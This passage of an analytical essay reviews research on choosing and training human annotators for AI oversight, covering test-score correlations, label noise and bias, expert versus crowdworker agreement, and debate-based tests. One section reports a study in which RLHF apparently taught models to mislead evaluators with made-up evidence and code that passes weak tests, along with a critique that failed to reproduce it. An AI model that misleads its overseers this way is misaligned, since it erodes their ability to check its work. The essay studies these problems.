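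Part of this gap may come from differences in the test questions rather than in training. The model trained on the shortcut-takers' questions was tested only on the more careful annotators' questions, which were probably harder, while the other models were tested on a mixture. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to test all the models on the same questions.

The length of the passage, the number of names in it and the number of questions a person had already written had almost no relation to the use of shortcuts (the correlations were at most 0.16). This suggests that the shortcuts depended more on the person than on the passage or tiredness, though tiredness may have had little time to build up, since nobody was supposed to write more than 32 questions.

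Malaviya and colleagues do not report the correlation between CRT scores and question quality, which would be the most useful figure for hiring. They show that CRT scores are related to shortcuts and that shortcuts are related to quality. If both correlations were 0.4 and shortcuts were the only connection, CRT scores would correlate with quality at only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to judging replies. A reviewer can check a written question for copying and repetition, but a labeler's choice between two replies looks the same whether or not they read either one.

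### Four tests and one oversight task

The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues is much closer to oversight. In it, 192 people questioned a chatbot and then chose between two answers. Afterwards they took four tests without the chatbot's help. The table shows how their test scores related to their accuracy on the main task.

| Test | Correlation with accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy (Berlin and Schwartz questions) | 0.25 | below 0.001 |
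| Syllogisms | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| CRT-2 | not significant | 0.37 |
| Lolo puzzle | not significant | 0.36 |

If these correlations are taken at face value, the tests are poor tools for hiring. A correlation of 0.25 means that numeracy accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. If both scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for numeracy has a 58% chance of being in the top half for accuracy, compared with 50% for someone picked at random. The syllogism result is weaker still, and with four tests, one p-value of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

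Numeracy and CRT-2 scores also predicted nothing in the researchers' fuller statistical models, which allowed for the topic and for differences between people and questions. Numeracy and syllogism scores predicted nothing when the researchers added them to simpler models. Two problems weaken this evidence against the tests. The fuller models of whether answers were correct failed to produce a solution, and some of the simpler models combined answers from before and after the conversation. The earlier answers were close to guesses, which would have diluted any effect of skill.

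The accuracy score is also hard to interpret, because people could score 75% by copying the chatbot. Numerate people may have judged the answers better, or they may have been quicker to realise that it's worth following a chatbot that is usually right. Accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong would help separate these explanations, but each participant had only one such question.

### Why weak correlations are hard to read

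Four questions are far too few to measure one person's accuracy. If everyone had the same 71% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. No test can predict luck, so the correlation with any test will be lower than the correlation with people's true accuracy. Statisticians call this attenuation:

r_observed = r_true × √(R_test × R_work),

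where R_test is the reliability of the test and R_work is the reliability of the measure of people's work. This is the correction applied earlier to the CRT and numeracy, written the other way round.

Recchia and colleagues do not report a reliability for the four-question score, but it can be estimated for any assumed spread in true accuracy. If average accuracy is p, the standard deviation of people's true accuracy is σ and each person answers n questions, then

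R_work = σ² / (σ² + [p(1 − p) − σ²] / n).

With p = 0.71, n = 4 and a true spread of 10 points, the reliability is 0.17. An observed correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.25 / √0.17, or about 0.6, even if the numeracy test were perfectly reliable. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed spread.

| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Reliability of four questions | True correlation implied by 0.25 |
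|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.05 | above 1, which is impossible |
| 10 points | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 15 points | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 20 points | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The correction also increases the uncertainty. With 192 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.25 runs from 0.11 to 0.38. At a reliability of 0.17, the corrected interval runs from 0.27 to 0.92, so numeracy might be anything from a modest predictor of who judges well to an excellent one.

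The result for the CRT-2 is just as inconclusive. A p-value of 0.37 with 192 people implies a correlation of about 0.06, either positive or negative. If it was positive, its confidence interval reaches 0.2, which corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.5 at the same reliability. The experiment therefore does not show that cognitive reflection is unimportant for oversight.

Asking each person more questions would make their accuracy scores more reliable. If true accuracy has a spread of 10 points, 48 questions would give a reliability of about 0.7. Recchia and colleagues asked 48 in their second experiment, but the participants who saw GPT-4's answers had such similar scores that there was little variation to predict. They did not take the cognitive tests, but they did report any experience of medicine, law or constructed languages. None of it significantly predicted how much probability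 they gave the correct answers. Researchers who want to find out which tests predict good labeling should also measure how well people judge before they see an AI's answer.

### What screening does to a correlation

Correlations also shrink when researchers study only people who have already passed a screening, an effect called range restriction. If everyone who remains has a fairly high test score, the differences between their scores are small and explain less of the difference in their work. If R is the correlation among all applicants and s is the standard deviation of test scores among those selected, as a fraction of the standard deviation among all applicants, the correlation among those selected is

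R × s / √(1 − R² + R²s²).

Suppose a test correlates at 0.5 with accuracy among all applicants. If a developer hires the half with the highest scores, the standard deviation of scores among the people hired is 0.60 times that of all applicants, and the correlation among them drops to 0.33. If the developer hires only the top 10%, it drops to 0.23. Someone who checked the test on current staff might conclude that it was nearly useless, even though the developer had used it to choose them. If the developer hired the top half and measured their accuracy with only four questions, at a reliability of 0.17, the correlation would fall to about 0.14.

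It is hard to know how much this affected the two studies. Malaviya and colleagues required at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98%, and Recchia and colleagues required a 97% approval rate on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. But a high approval rate does not guarantee even basic attention, as Zhang and colleagues found when they looked for people to judge summaries. Recchia and colleagues also replaced people who rushed or misunderstood the instructions, which probably narrowed the range more.

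A study can instead overstate how well a test predicts labeling if it includes people who aren't trying. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on both the test and the task, so a few dozen such people can create a strong correlation even if the test cannot rank the people who make an effort.

### Vocabulary and judgements of relevance

A vocabulary test did better in a task that resembles everyday labelling. In *Effects of objective and subjective competence*, Samimi, Ravana and colleagues asked 154 crowd workers whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. Each batch contained four pages on different topics, followed by ten vocabulary questions with four options each. The researchers discarded 81 of the 400 batches because the worker got three or fewer vocabulary questions right, close to the average of 2.5 expected from guessing.

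In the remaining batches, vocabulary scores correlated at 0.32 with accuracy, measured as agreement with an expert assessor. Workers who got nine or ten words right agreed with the expert 76% of the time, compared with 62% for those who got four to eight. Samimi and colleagues cite earlier research in which expert assessors agreed with each other 70% to 80% of the time, about as often as the high-scoring workers agreed with the expert.

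The correlation of 0.32 probably understates the link with true accuracy, because each accuracy score rests on only four judgements. Within the two groups, accuracy had a standard deviation of 21 to 25 points, and chance alone would produce about 23. The vocabulary test may have captured much of any consistent difference in accuracy.

But skill may not explain all of that difference. Workers took the vocabulary test straight after judging the pages, so someone in a hurry would have done badly on both. The researchers also analysed the 319 batches they kept as if each came from a different person, although 147 workers supplied them. This makes the result look more certain than it is.

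Workers' ratings of themselves were a mixed guide to their accuracy. Accuracy rose from 47% for the judgements they were least confident in to 73% for those they were most confident in. But workers who claimed extensive knowledge of a topic were right 60% of the time, compared with 66% for those who claimed minimal knowledge. Samimi and colleagues suggest that less competent workers may overrate their knowledge, or that knowledgeable people may have firmer opinions and so disagree with the expert more often.

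### Attention and memory tests

Some researchers have tried tests that need little language or arithmetic. Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues (2020), in *CrowdCog*, gave Mechanical Turk workers up to five quick tests of attention and memory:

- In the Stroop test, people see a word such as "blue" printed in green and have to name the colour of the letters.
- In the flanker test, they report the direction of an arrow surrounded by others that may point the opposite way.
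- In the task-switching test, they see a letter and a number and have to alternate between two rules, such as whether the letter is a vowel and whether the number is even.
- In the 3-back test, they watch a series of letters and say whether each matches the one three places earlier.
- In the pointing test, they search boxes for a hidden reward and have to remember which ones they have already opened.

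A statistical model, based on earlier data from 102 workers, used the scores to predict each worker's accuracy on four kinds of work. The system then gave each worker a random task from those on which the model predicted more than 50% accuracy. The table compares these workers' accuracy with that of two groups who chose their own tasks. Workers in the second group had also completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate of 95% or more.

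| Task | No selection | Assigned by test scores | Selected by track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the sentiment of sentences | 58.3% | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| Counting infected blood cells | 57.8% | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| Finding objects in paintings | 65.0% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| Transcribing old handwriting | 69.5% | 70.3% | 84.7% |

Overall, workers assigned by their test scores were significantly more accurate than workers who were not selected at all, but not significantly different from workers selected by track record (p = 0.27). Checking a track record costs nothing extra, so the tests are most useful for workers who do not have one yet. The tests hardly helped with transcription, where workers with a good record did far better.

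It is unclear how much of the improvement came from measuring ability. Only 63 of the 239 workers who started in the condition with assigned tasks received a task. Most of the others left after two tests, while 72% of those who finished all five received at least one task. People willing to take five tests are probably more conscientious than average, and they may have worked more accurately whatever their scores. The researchers also ran the conditions separately instead of randomly assigning workers to them, and counted some answers from workers who had chosen to follow a recommendation.

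The tests were expensive for such a small job. Hettiachchi and colleagues estimate that three answers to each of the 42 questions would cost $48.31 with testing, including $31.93 for the tests. Nine answers per question without testing would cost slightly more ($49.14), and they were less accurate. A larger job would spread the cost of testing over more labels.

The strongest correlation comes from the smallest study. For *Task Routing and Assignment in Crowdsourcing based on Cognitive Abilities*, Goncalves, Feldman and colleagues brought 24 people into a laboratory for up to two hours. The participants took eight paper tests, such as finding hidden figures and unscrambling words, and did eight kinds of online task, such as proofreading and recognising birds. Their average test scores and average task scores correlated at 0.89. Even with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from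 0.76 to 0.95.

Long tests and many tasks per person reduce the effect of luck, which helps to explain the high correlation. The tests also resembled the work, since unscrambling a sentence takes some of the skills needed to correct one. No participant was a native English speaker, so differences in their English could have affected both sets of scores. A developer hiring only fluent speakers should expect a lower correlation.

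### What forecasting tournaments add

Forecasting research offers a better comparison between general tests and samples of the work. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for world events, and their accuracy can be measured once the outcomes are known. Researchers can then compare how well a reasoning test and a forecaster's past accuracy predict their later accuracy.

General ability helps. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared traits measured before two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, a talk by Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), also lists numerical reasoning as a predictor, citing a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues. The other predictors it lists are good calibration, giving probabilities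 that are consistent with one another, and revising beliefs in small steps.

But past accuracy predicts better than any of these. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) say that accurate forecasts require knowledge and reasoning, but that a forecaster's record is the best predictor of future accuracy. A record probably reflects things a reasoning test doesn't measure, such as effort, subject knowledge and the habit of checking the news.

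A forecaster's track record takes months to build up. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour alternative that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. Researchers can get a result that high only if they measure accuracy very precisely. If a score for people's work has a reliability of 0.17, even a perfect test could explain only 17% of its variance.

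A commentary also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, in the newsletter Telling the Future, links forecasting ability to recognising and extending patterns, reasoning about probability and applying decision rules. These skills are parts of forecasting itself, which may be why tasks that test them predict forecasting ability so well. According to the commentary, the test is particularly good at identifying the worst forecasters. If tests of annotators work the same way, they will be more useful for rejecting weak applicants than for finding the "superjudges" that Irving and Askell hoped for.

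### General tests or samples of the work?

*Cognition-based Task Routing* (Feldman and Bernstein, 2014) sets out the comparison a developer needs between predicting annotators' performance from cognitive tests, from their earlier tasks, and from both. Its preliminary results suggested that cognitive tests improve the prediction. How much they improve it depends on how many gold questions (questions with known answers) the developer can include.

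Gold questions from the job are a sample of the work, and the correlation between an annotator's score on them and their true accuracy is √R_work. If annotators' true accuracy averages 71% with a spread of 10 points, this correlation is 0.71 for 20 gold questions and 0.84 for 48. A general test that had a true correlation of 0.6 with accuracy on the job would predict that accuracy as well as about 11 gold questions, and one with a true correlation of 0.3 would predict it as well as about two.

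For quick labels, a developer should therefore usually prefer gold questions, since an annotator can answer 20 of them in a few minutes. That preference may not hold for difficult oversight. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question, so 11 questions would take more than three and a half hours, while the combined numeracy test takes under four minutes. If the test's true correlation with accuracy is near 0.6, it would be an excellent use of four minutes. If the correlation is nearer 0.3, the test would still be worth giving, but not as the main basis for hiring.

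Combining 20 gold questions with a general test that has a true correlation of 0.6 would raise the correlation from 0.71 to about 0.78, assuming luck on the gold questions is unrelated to the test score.

A sample of the work safely predicts performance only on similar work, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that even two tasks about judging summaries may differ too much for one to predict the other. A developer who often moves annotators between jobs has more reason to use general tests, and should match them to the work. Vocabulary tests have the best support for work that involves judging whether a text fits a request, at least among people whose English varies widely. Attention and memory tests have some support for short visual tasks and simple classification, but choosing people with a good track record worked as well or better.

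There is much less evidence that any general test predicts who will be good at checking an AI's answers. Numeracy is the most promising of the four that Recchia and colleagues tried, but their results cannot show whether it predicts who catches the AI's mistakes. Until a study tests this by giving each person many wrong answers to check, developers have better reason to test people on a sample of the job that contains known errors.

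## How much do differences in skill change the labels and the models trained on them?

More labels can make up for annotators' random mistakes, but not for a bias they share. A model trained on those labels learns the bias as if it were a preference. Experts and crowdworkers label the same replies differently, but there is much less evidence on how much this difference affects the trained models.

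### What random mistakes cost and what biases teach

Suppose a share p of careful annotators would prefer reply A to reply B, and a share e of all clicks flip at random. The recorded share of votes for A is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e.

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, this gives the 74% in the earlier example about medicines. Subtracting one half gives

recorded share − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5),

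so A keeps its majority as long as fewer than half the clicks flip. But its margin over an even split shrinks from 40 points to 24, and a smaller margin takes more labels to detect. For closely matched replies, the number of labels needed for the same certainty grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)².

| Clicks that flip at random | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times as many |
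| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

One label from an annotator who flips 10% of their labels is worth about four from an annotator who flips 30%. A developer could pay the better annotator almost four times as much per label and still save money.

Bias affects labels differently from random error, even when both reduce average accuracy by the same amount. Suppose two annotators both ignore the content on 40% of comparisons and choose the better reply 90% of the time on the rest. When ignoring the content, the first clicks at random, and so picks the better reply 74% of the time overall. The second picks the longer reply instead, and so is right 94% of the time when the better reply is longer (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) and 54% of the time when it is shorter (0.6 × 0.9). If the better reply is longer half the time, the second annotator also averages 74%, and both would get the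 same score on a set of gold questions.

Their labels would produce very different reward models. If everyone labelled like the second annotator, a reward model that fitted the labels would score a reply about 1.5 points higher for being better than its rival and 1.3 points higher for being longer. A chatbot trained with it would be rewarded nearly as much for writing longer replies as for writing better ones. If, on half the comparisons, annotators picked the longer reply without reading either one, they would choose the worse reply 55% of the time when it was longer.

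### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between replies from six AI models. Two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant subject.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared labels from experts and crowdworkers. Pairs of annotators often disagreed, so Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts' label (A, B or a tie) differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these comparisons, and the two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885. Experts and crowdworkers may well differ more often across the whole dataset, because comparisons on which both pairs agree are probably easier.

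The 9.2% measures how often crowdworkers and experts disagreed, not how often crowdworkers were wrong, because MultiPref has no trusted answers. The two experts also gave different labels from each other 50.1% of the time across the full dataset. Jha also looked at a second dataset, MT-Bench, in which the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts had judged the same replies. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. The tasks were different, but these two groups of experts contradicted each other about as often as experts and crowdworkers did in MultiPref, so much of the gap in MultiPref may be what one would find between any two small groups.

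Whether the gap matters depends on how a developer uses the labels. The six models in MultiPref ranked in the same order under expert and crowdworker labels, because many of the differences cancelled out in the averages. Switching from experts to crowdworkers still typically moved a model's win rate by about two points. Jha estimates that a change of that size would alter the order of at least two models in 28% of six-model rankings, 86% of ten-model rankings and nearly all twenty-model rankings.

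Reward models train on individual comparisons, so they might reflect more of the difference between expert and crowdworker labels than a ranking does. Jha suggests this but did not train a reward model to test it. In the nearest evidence, three open-weight AI models acting as judges agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. That gap is small compared with the effect of swapping the order of the two replies, which reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons.

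### Labels from specialists

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators, with a separate pool of annotators for each kind of work. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge non-English replies. The general pool had no such requirement.

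The published agreement figures don't help in comparing the pools, because the researchers calculated them after cleaning the data. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.896 for the general pool, 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for other languages. Three to five people had labelled each comparison. The researchers kept the three labels that agreed best, then dropped the comparison if those three were still far apart. Selecting labels this way can produce agreement even when people label at random. If five people flip coins to choose between two replies, at least three will always choose the same one. In an earlier dataset from the same series, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), agreement was 0.489 on the raw labels and 0.878 after similar cleaning.

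The accuracy of the resulting reward models is more informative. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on each pool's labels and tested each version on two benchmarks that check whether a reward model gives the better of two replies a higher score.

| Annotators | Comparisons in the dataset | Accuracy on RM-Bench | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
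| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Other languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

No pool is clearly best. The science specialists' labels did about as well as the general pool's with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. Each of their labels might have been more useful, or a model might learn most of what it can from the first 5,000 comparisons, whoever labels them. The prompts also differed between pools, so the comparison has the same kind of weakness as Malaviya and colleagues' test of models trained on shortcut-takers' questions.

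Surprisingly, the model trained on the code specialists' labels was right on 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding questions, compared with 59.5% for the model trained on the general pool's labels and 66.7% for the one trained on the science pool's. Wang and colleagues suspect that their guidelines were the cause, because they told the software engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark counts only correctness. If they are right, the specialists did what the guidelines asked, and those instructions affected the result more than their expertise did.

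In the table, the model trained on labels from the general pool was about as accurate as most of the models trained on specialists' labels. This gives little support to the view in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) that many reward models already outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human labels can still improve them.

### How often professionals agree

If differences in skill caused most disagreement, highly qualified people should agree. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, physicians judged whether a reply met a given criterion, such as recommending emergency care when a patient needs it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. Nearly every case had judgements from two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

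The physicians' agreement is weaker than it sounds because they said yes 77% of the time. Two people who said yes at random at that rate would disagree on only 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. The physicians' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is therefore a little under 0.4.

Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the case or on chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

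The 2.4% measures how much the physicians differed in their overall tendency to say yes, so they may still have differed in skill. A physician who wrongly approved some replies and wrongly rejected as many others would look ordinary on this measure. The analysis can't detect such errors because HealthBench has no answer key apart from the physicians' own judgements. The physicians were also a selected group, and a pool that included laypeople would probably vary more.

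A separate panel of physicians had sorted the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Disagreement was 28.0% where the user had left out something important or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain. A developer who wants physicians to agree should therefore start by giving them complete cases, though missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

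AI graders now agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that, on a score for agreement with individual physicians, the average physician gets 0.65, GPT-4.1 (a 2025 model) gets 0.71, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 0.62. A grader that answers as most physicians would has an advantage on this measure, because each physician's personal quirks lower their agreement with other physicians. GPT-4.1 could therefore score higher than the average physician without having better medical judgement.

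GDPval's professional graders, who agreed with each other 71% of the time, agreed with an automated grader based on GPT-5 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues score each pair of verdicts as

1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

where H is 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Someone who called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%, so 71% is less impressive than it looks. Agreement was highest for the weakest AI models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. As AI work improves, even expert graders can be expected to agree less.

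### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides some of the clearest evidence that annotators reward style over substance. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the ratings most, and much more than factual errors did.

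The researchers then instructed the AI models to write assertively or cautiously, without telling the crowdworkers. The researchers checked up to 60 replies in each style themselves to estimate the true error rate.

| Style the AI was told to use | Replies in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Replies in which the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
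| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive replies, where the researchers found the most. With so few replies per style, the difference between the 12.5% and 24.6% error rates the researchers found could be chance, but the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is too large for that. Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they still marked errors in assertive replies at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. The researchers knew what they were looking for, which may have made them stricter, but strictness alone would not explain why the gap was so much wider for assertive replies than for cautious ones.

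Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall ratings, so a reward model trained on such ratings would probably learn to favour confident text. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2's replies sounded more assertive than equally well-rated replies from a model trained without reinforcement learning. This is only suggestive evidence of such an effect, because the two models differed in many other ways.

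Two reward models that Wang and colleagues trained in 2025 provide newer evidence, this time about reply length. One learned from the three English-language pools and the other from the pool for other languages. When the correct and incorrect replies were both short, each model chose correctly about 85% of the time. When the incorrect reply was long instead, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model and 78.3% for the other.

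The result shows that two carefully collected sets of human labels can produce reward models with very different weaknesses. It does not prove that the English annotators had a stronger preference for length, because the English pools worked for one labelling company, the other pool worked for another, and the prompts came from different sources.

Wang and colleagues then trained chatbots with each reward model. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares replies to difficult prompts, the chatbot scored 62.4 before this training, 87.0 after training with the English reward model, and only 69.8 after training with the other. The English reward model produced the higher-scoring chatbot even though it was more biased toward long answers. This may be because AI judges also favor long answers, in which case the benchmark would reward the same bias.

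### Did approval training make models more misleading?

If annotators miss errors in persuasive text, training a model on their approval might make its errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two small models, one that answered questions about long texts and one that wrote programs. People judged whether the models' outputs from before and after reinforcement learning were correct. They had three minutes for each answer about a text and ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test.

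For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because their human evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after |
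|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the made-up evidence more convincing after training, and the model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The programs became harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators took at least as long as before, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers instead, the models misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

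A later critique casts serious doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the three set-ups, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim. Although the other two have not been retested in this way, the figures in the table are not a reliable guide to the effects of ordinary training.

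Even taken at face value, the experiment provides little evidence about differences in skill. All the evaluators were experienced readers or programmers, and Wen and colleagues did not compare stronger evaluators with weaker ones. It is therefore unknown whether better annotators would have prevented the effect or only delayed it.

### Disagreements that better annotators would not remove

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; first released in 2024) read comparisons from MultiPref and the related dataset HelpSteer2 to check whether annotators disagree because some of them are careless, as a developer might assume. Even excluding cases in which annotators had only slight preferences, they preferred different replies in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

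The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out most disputes about refusals.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
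| How technical the reply is | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

A user made an unclear request, asking the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one reply the chatbot described itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it displayed the prompt where a user would type commands. Both are reasonable readings of the request. An annotator who knew more about databases might prefer the second, but even an expert could not establish what the user wanted.

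Annotators disagreed on 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref, and errors played a part in 14% of those disagreements, or about 5.5% of all comparisons. In HelpSteer2, they disagreed on 24% of comparisons, and errors played a part in 24% of those disagreements, or about 5.8% of all comparisons. Most of the disagreements would have remained even if annotators had noticed every error and agreed on how serious it was.

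Skill could still matter, because an error that every annotator misses causes no disagreement and so does not appear in these figures. Taste and bias are also hard to separate. Preferring a short answer about necklaces is a taste, but the same annotator might prefer a short answer about medicines that leaves out a warning. The researchers also judged the causes themselves, from samples of 50 to 100 disagreements per dataset, with only moderate agreement (kappa was just under 0.6).

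Standard reward models handle such disagreements badly. When annotators agreed, one model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 scored one reply 1.57 points above the other, on a scale from 1 to 5. When annotators strongly preferred opposite replies, the gap was still 1.34 points. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn one side's preferences almost as strongly as those that all annotators shared.

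To address this, the researchers trained a reward model on every annotator's label instead of the majority's, and had it predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. They then measured how often each model rated a divisive comparison as more divisive than one on which people agreed. On MultiPref, standard models did so about 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while the new model did so 61.5% of the time. Both kinds of model correctly predicted which reply people preferred about 66% of the time. A developer could use the new kind of model to find divisive comparisons and then decide how the chatbot should handle them.

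### Does training annotators help?

There is little controlled evidence on whether training narrows the gap between weaker and stronger annotators. Most relevant studies changed the instructions or the form, and measured agreement instead of accuracy.

*DMoERM* (2024) comes closest to a controlled experiment. It randomly divided 200 pairs of creative texts into two sets. For one set, three annotators chose the better text in each pair. For the other, they first scored each text on five qualities: fit with the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic. They agreed more often on the better text when they had scored the qualities first. But this shows only that a shared list leads people to weigh the same things. The list did not include factual accuracy, so annotators who used it to judge factual replies might agree with each other and overlook the same mistakes.

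Instructions can also direct attention towards errors. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, used subject experts paid $250 an hour, who still had trouble agreeing. They agreed more when new guidelines told them to concentrate on major errors and omissions. These experts already knew their subjects, so the result doesn't show whether novices can learn to find such errors.

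Hosking and colleagues' experiment suggests that a checklist may not be enough. People who had checked a text for specific errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely than other people's ratings did, though some of this may be because the same person marked the errors and gave the rating. More importantly, the people with the checklist missed most of the factual errors. The checklist led them to give more weight to the errors they noticed, but it did not provide the knowledge or patience needed to find the others.

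By the formula above, training that reduced random flips from 30% of clicks to 20% would make each label worth about 2.25 times as much, so it could pay for itself quickly on a big project. Bias is harder to train away than random error. It is also harder to detect, because an average score can hide it, as it did for the annotator who favoured long replies. To check whether training had reduced such bias, a developer would need to test annotators before and after on comparisons in which the longer or more confident reply is the wrong one.

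## How can annotators be tested on questions they could not answer alone?

Testing annotators requires questions with known answers, but oversight matters most on questions nobody can yet answer. If a developer knew the correct answers, it could train an AI system on them directly and would have little need for annotators. Researchers therefore use questions whose answers they know but the annotator does not. They can withhold a text that contains the answer, choose a subject the annotator has never studied, or plant an error in a piece of work and see whether the annotator finds it.

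### What makes a question usable

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell listed nine criteria for choosing questions to test debate judges. Most of these criteria also apply to other tests of oversight.

| Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|
| The tester knows the true answer | Without it, nobody can score the judge |
| False answers are plausible | An obvious answer requires no skill |
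| The debaters know more than the judge | Otherwise the tester could simply ask the judge |
| A full proof is too long for the debate | Otherwise one debater could settle the question alone |
| The judge can check some facts | Otherwise the judge has to guess whom to believe |
| Nothing except the arguments gives the liar away | People may hesitate when they lie, and an AI may not |
| There are enough questions, judges and debaters | Small samples leave too much to chance |
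| The question involves a known bias (optional) | The tester can see whether debate reduces the bias |
| The task is realistic (ideally) | Results from puzzles may not carry over to real work |

Irving and Askell pointed out that several of these criteria conflict. Questions must be easy enough for the tester to know the true answer, but hard enough for wrong answers to be plausible. Each restriction on the questions also makes it harder to find enough of them, and realistic tasks meet the other criteria less easily than artificial ones do.

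Their picture game is easy to run and meets most of the criteria. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about which it is. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw to support their claims and, at the end, one pixel chosen by each debater. The tester never runs out of questions and knows the answer to each one, but the game doesn't resemble any real task. A judge can also ruin it by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because a liar may struggle to invent them that fast.

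Debates between experts are more realistic. Irving and Askell tried a few about theoretical computer science, with a layperson as the judge. In one, the layperson misunderstood the question and believed the lying expert, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. The mistake therefore revealed little about how well the layperson weighed arguments. In a later debate, one judge could ask questions throughout, and other judges then read the finished transcript, which didn't show any hesitation by the lying expert.

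Letting judges check facts also conflicts with the aim of testing them on questions they could not answer alone, because a judge who can check everything does not need the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al.), debaters revealed an average of only 3.5% of each story, which gave judges some solid facts but far too few to work out the plot for themselves.

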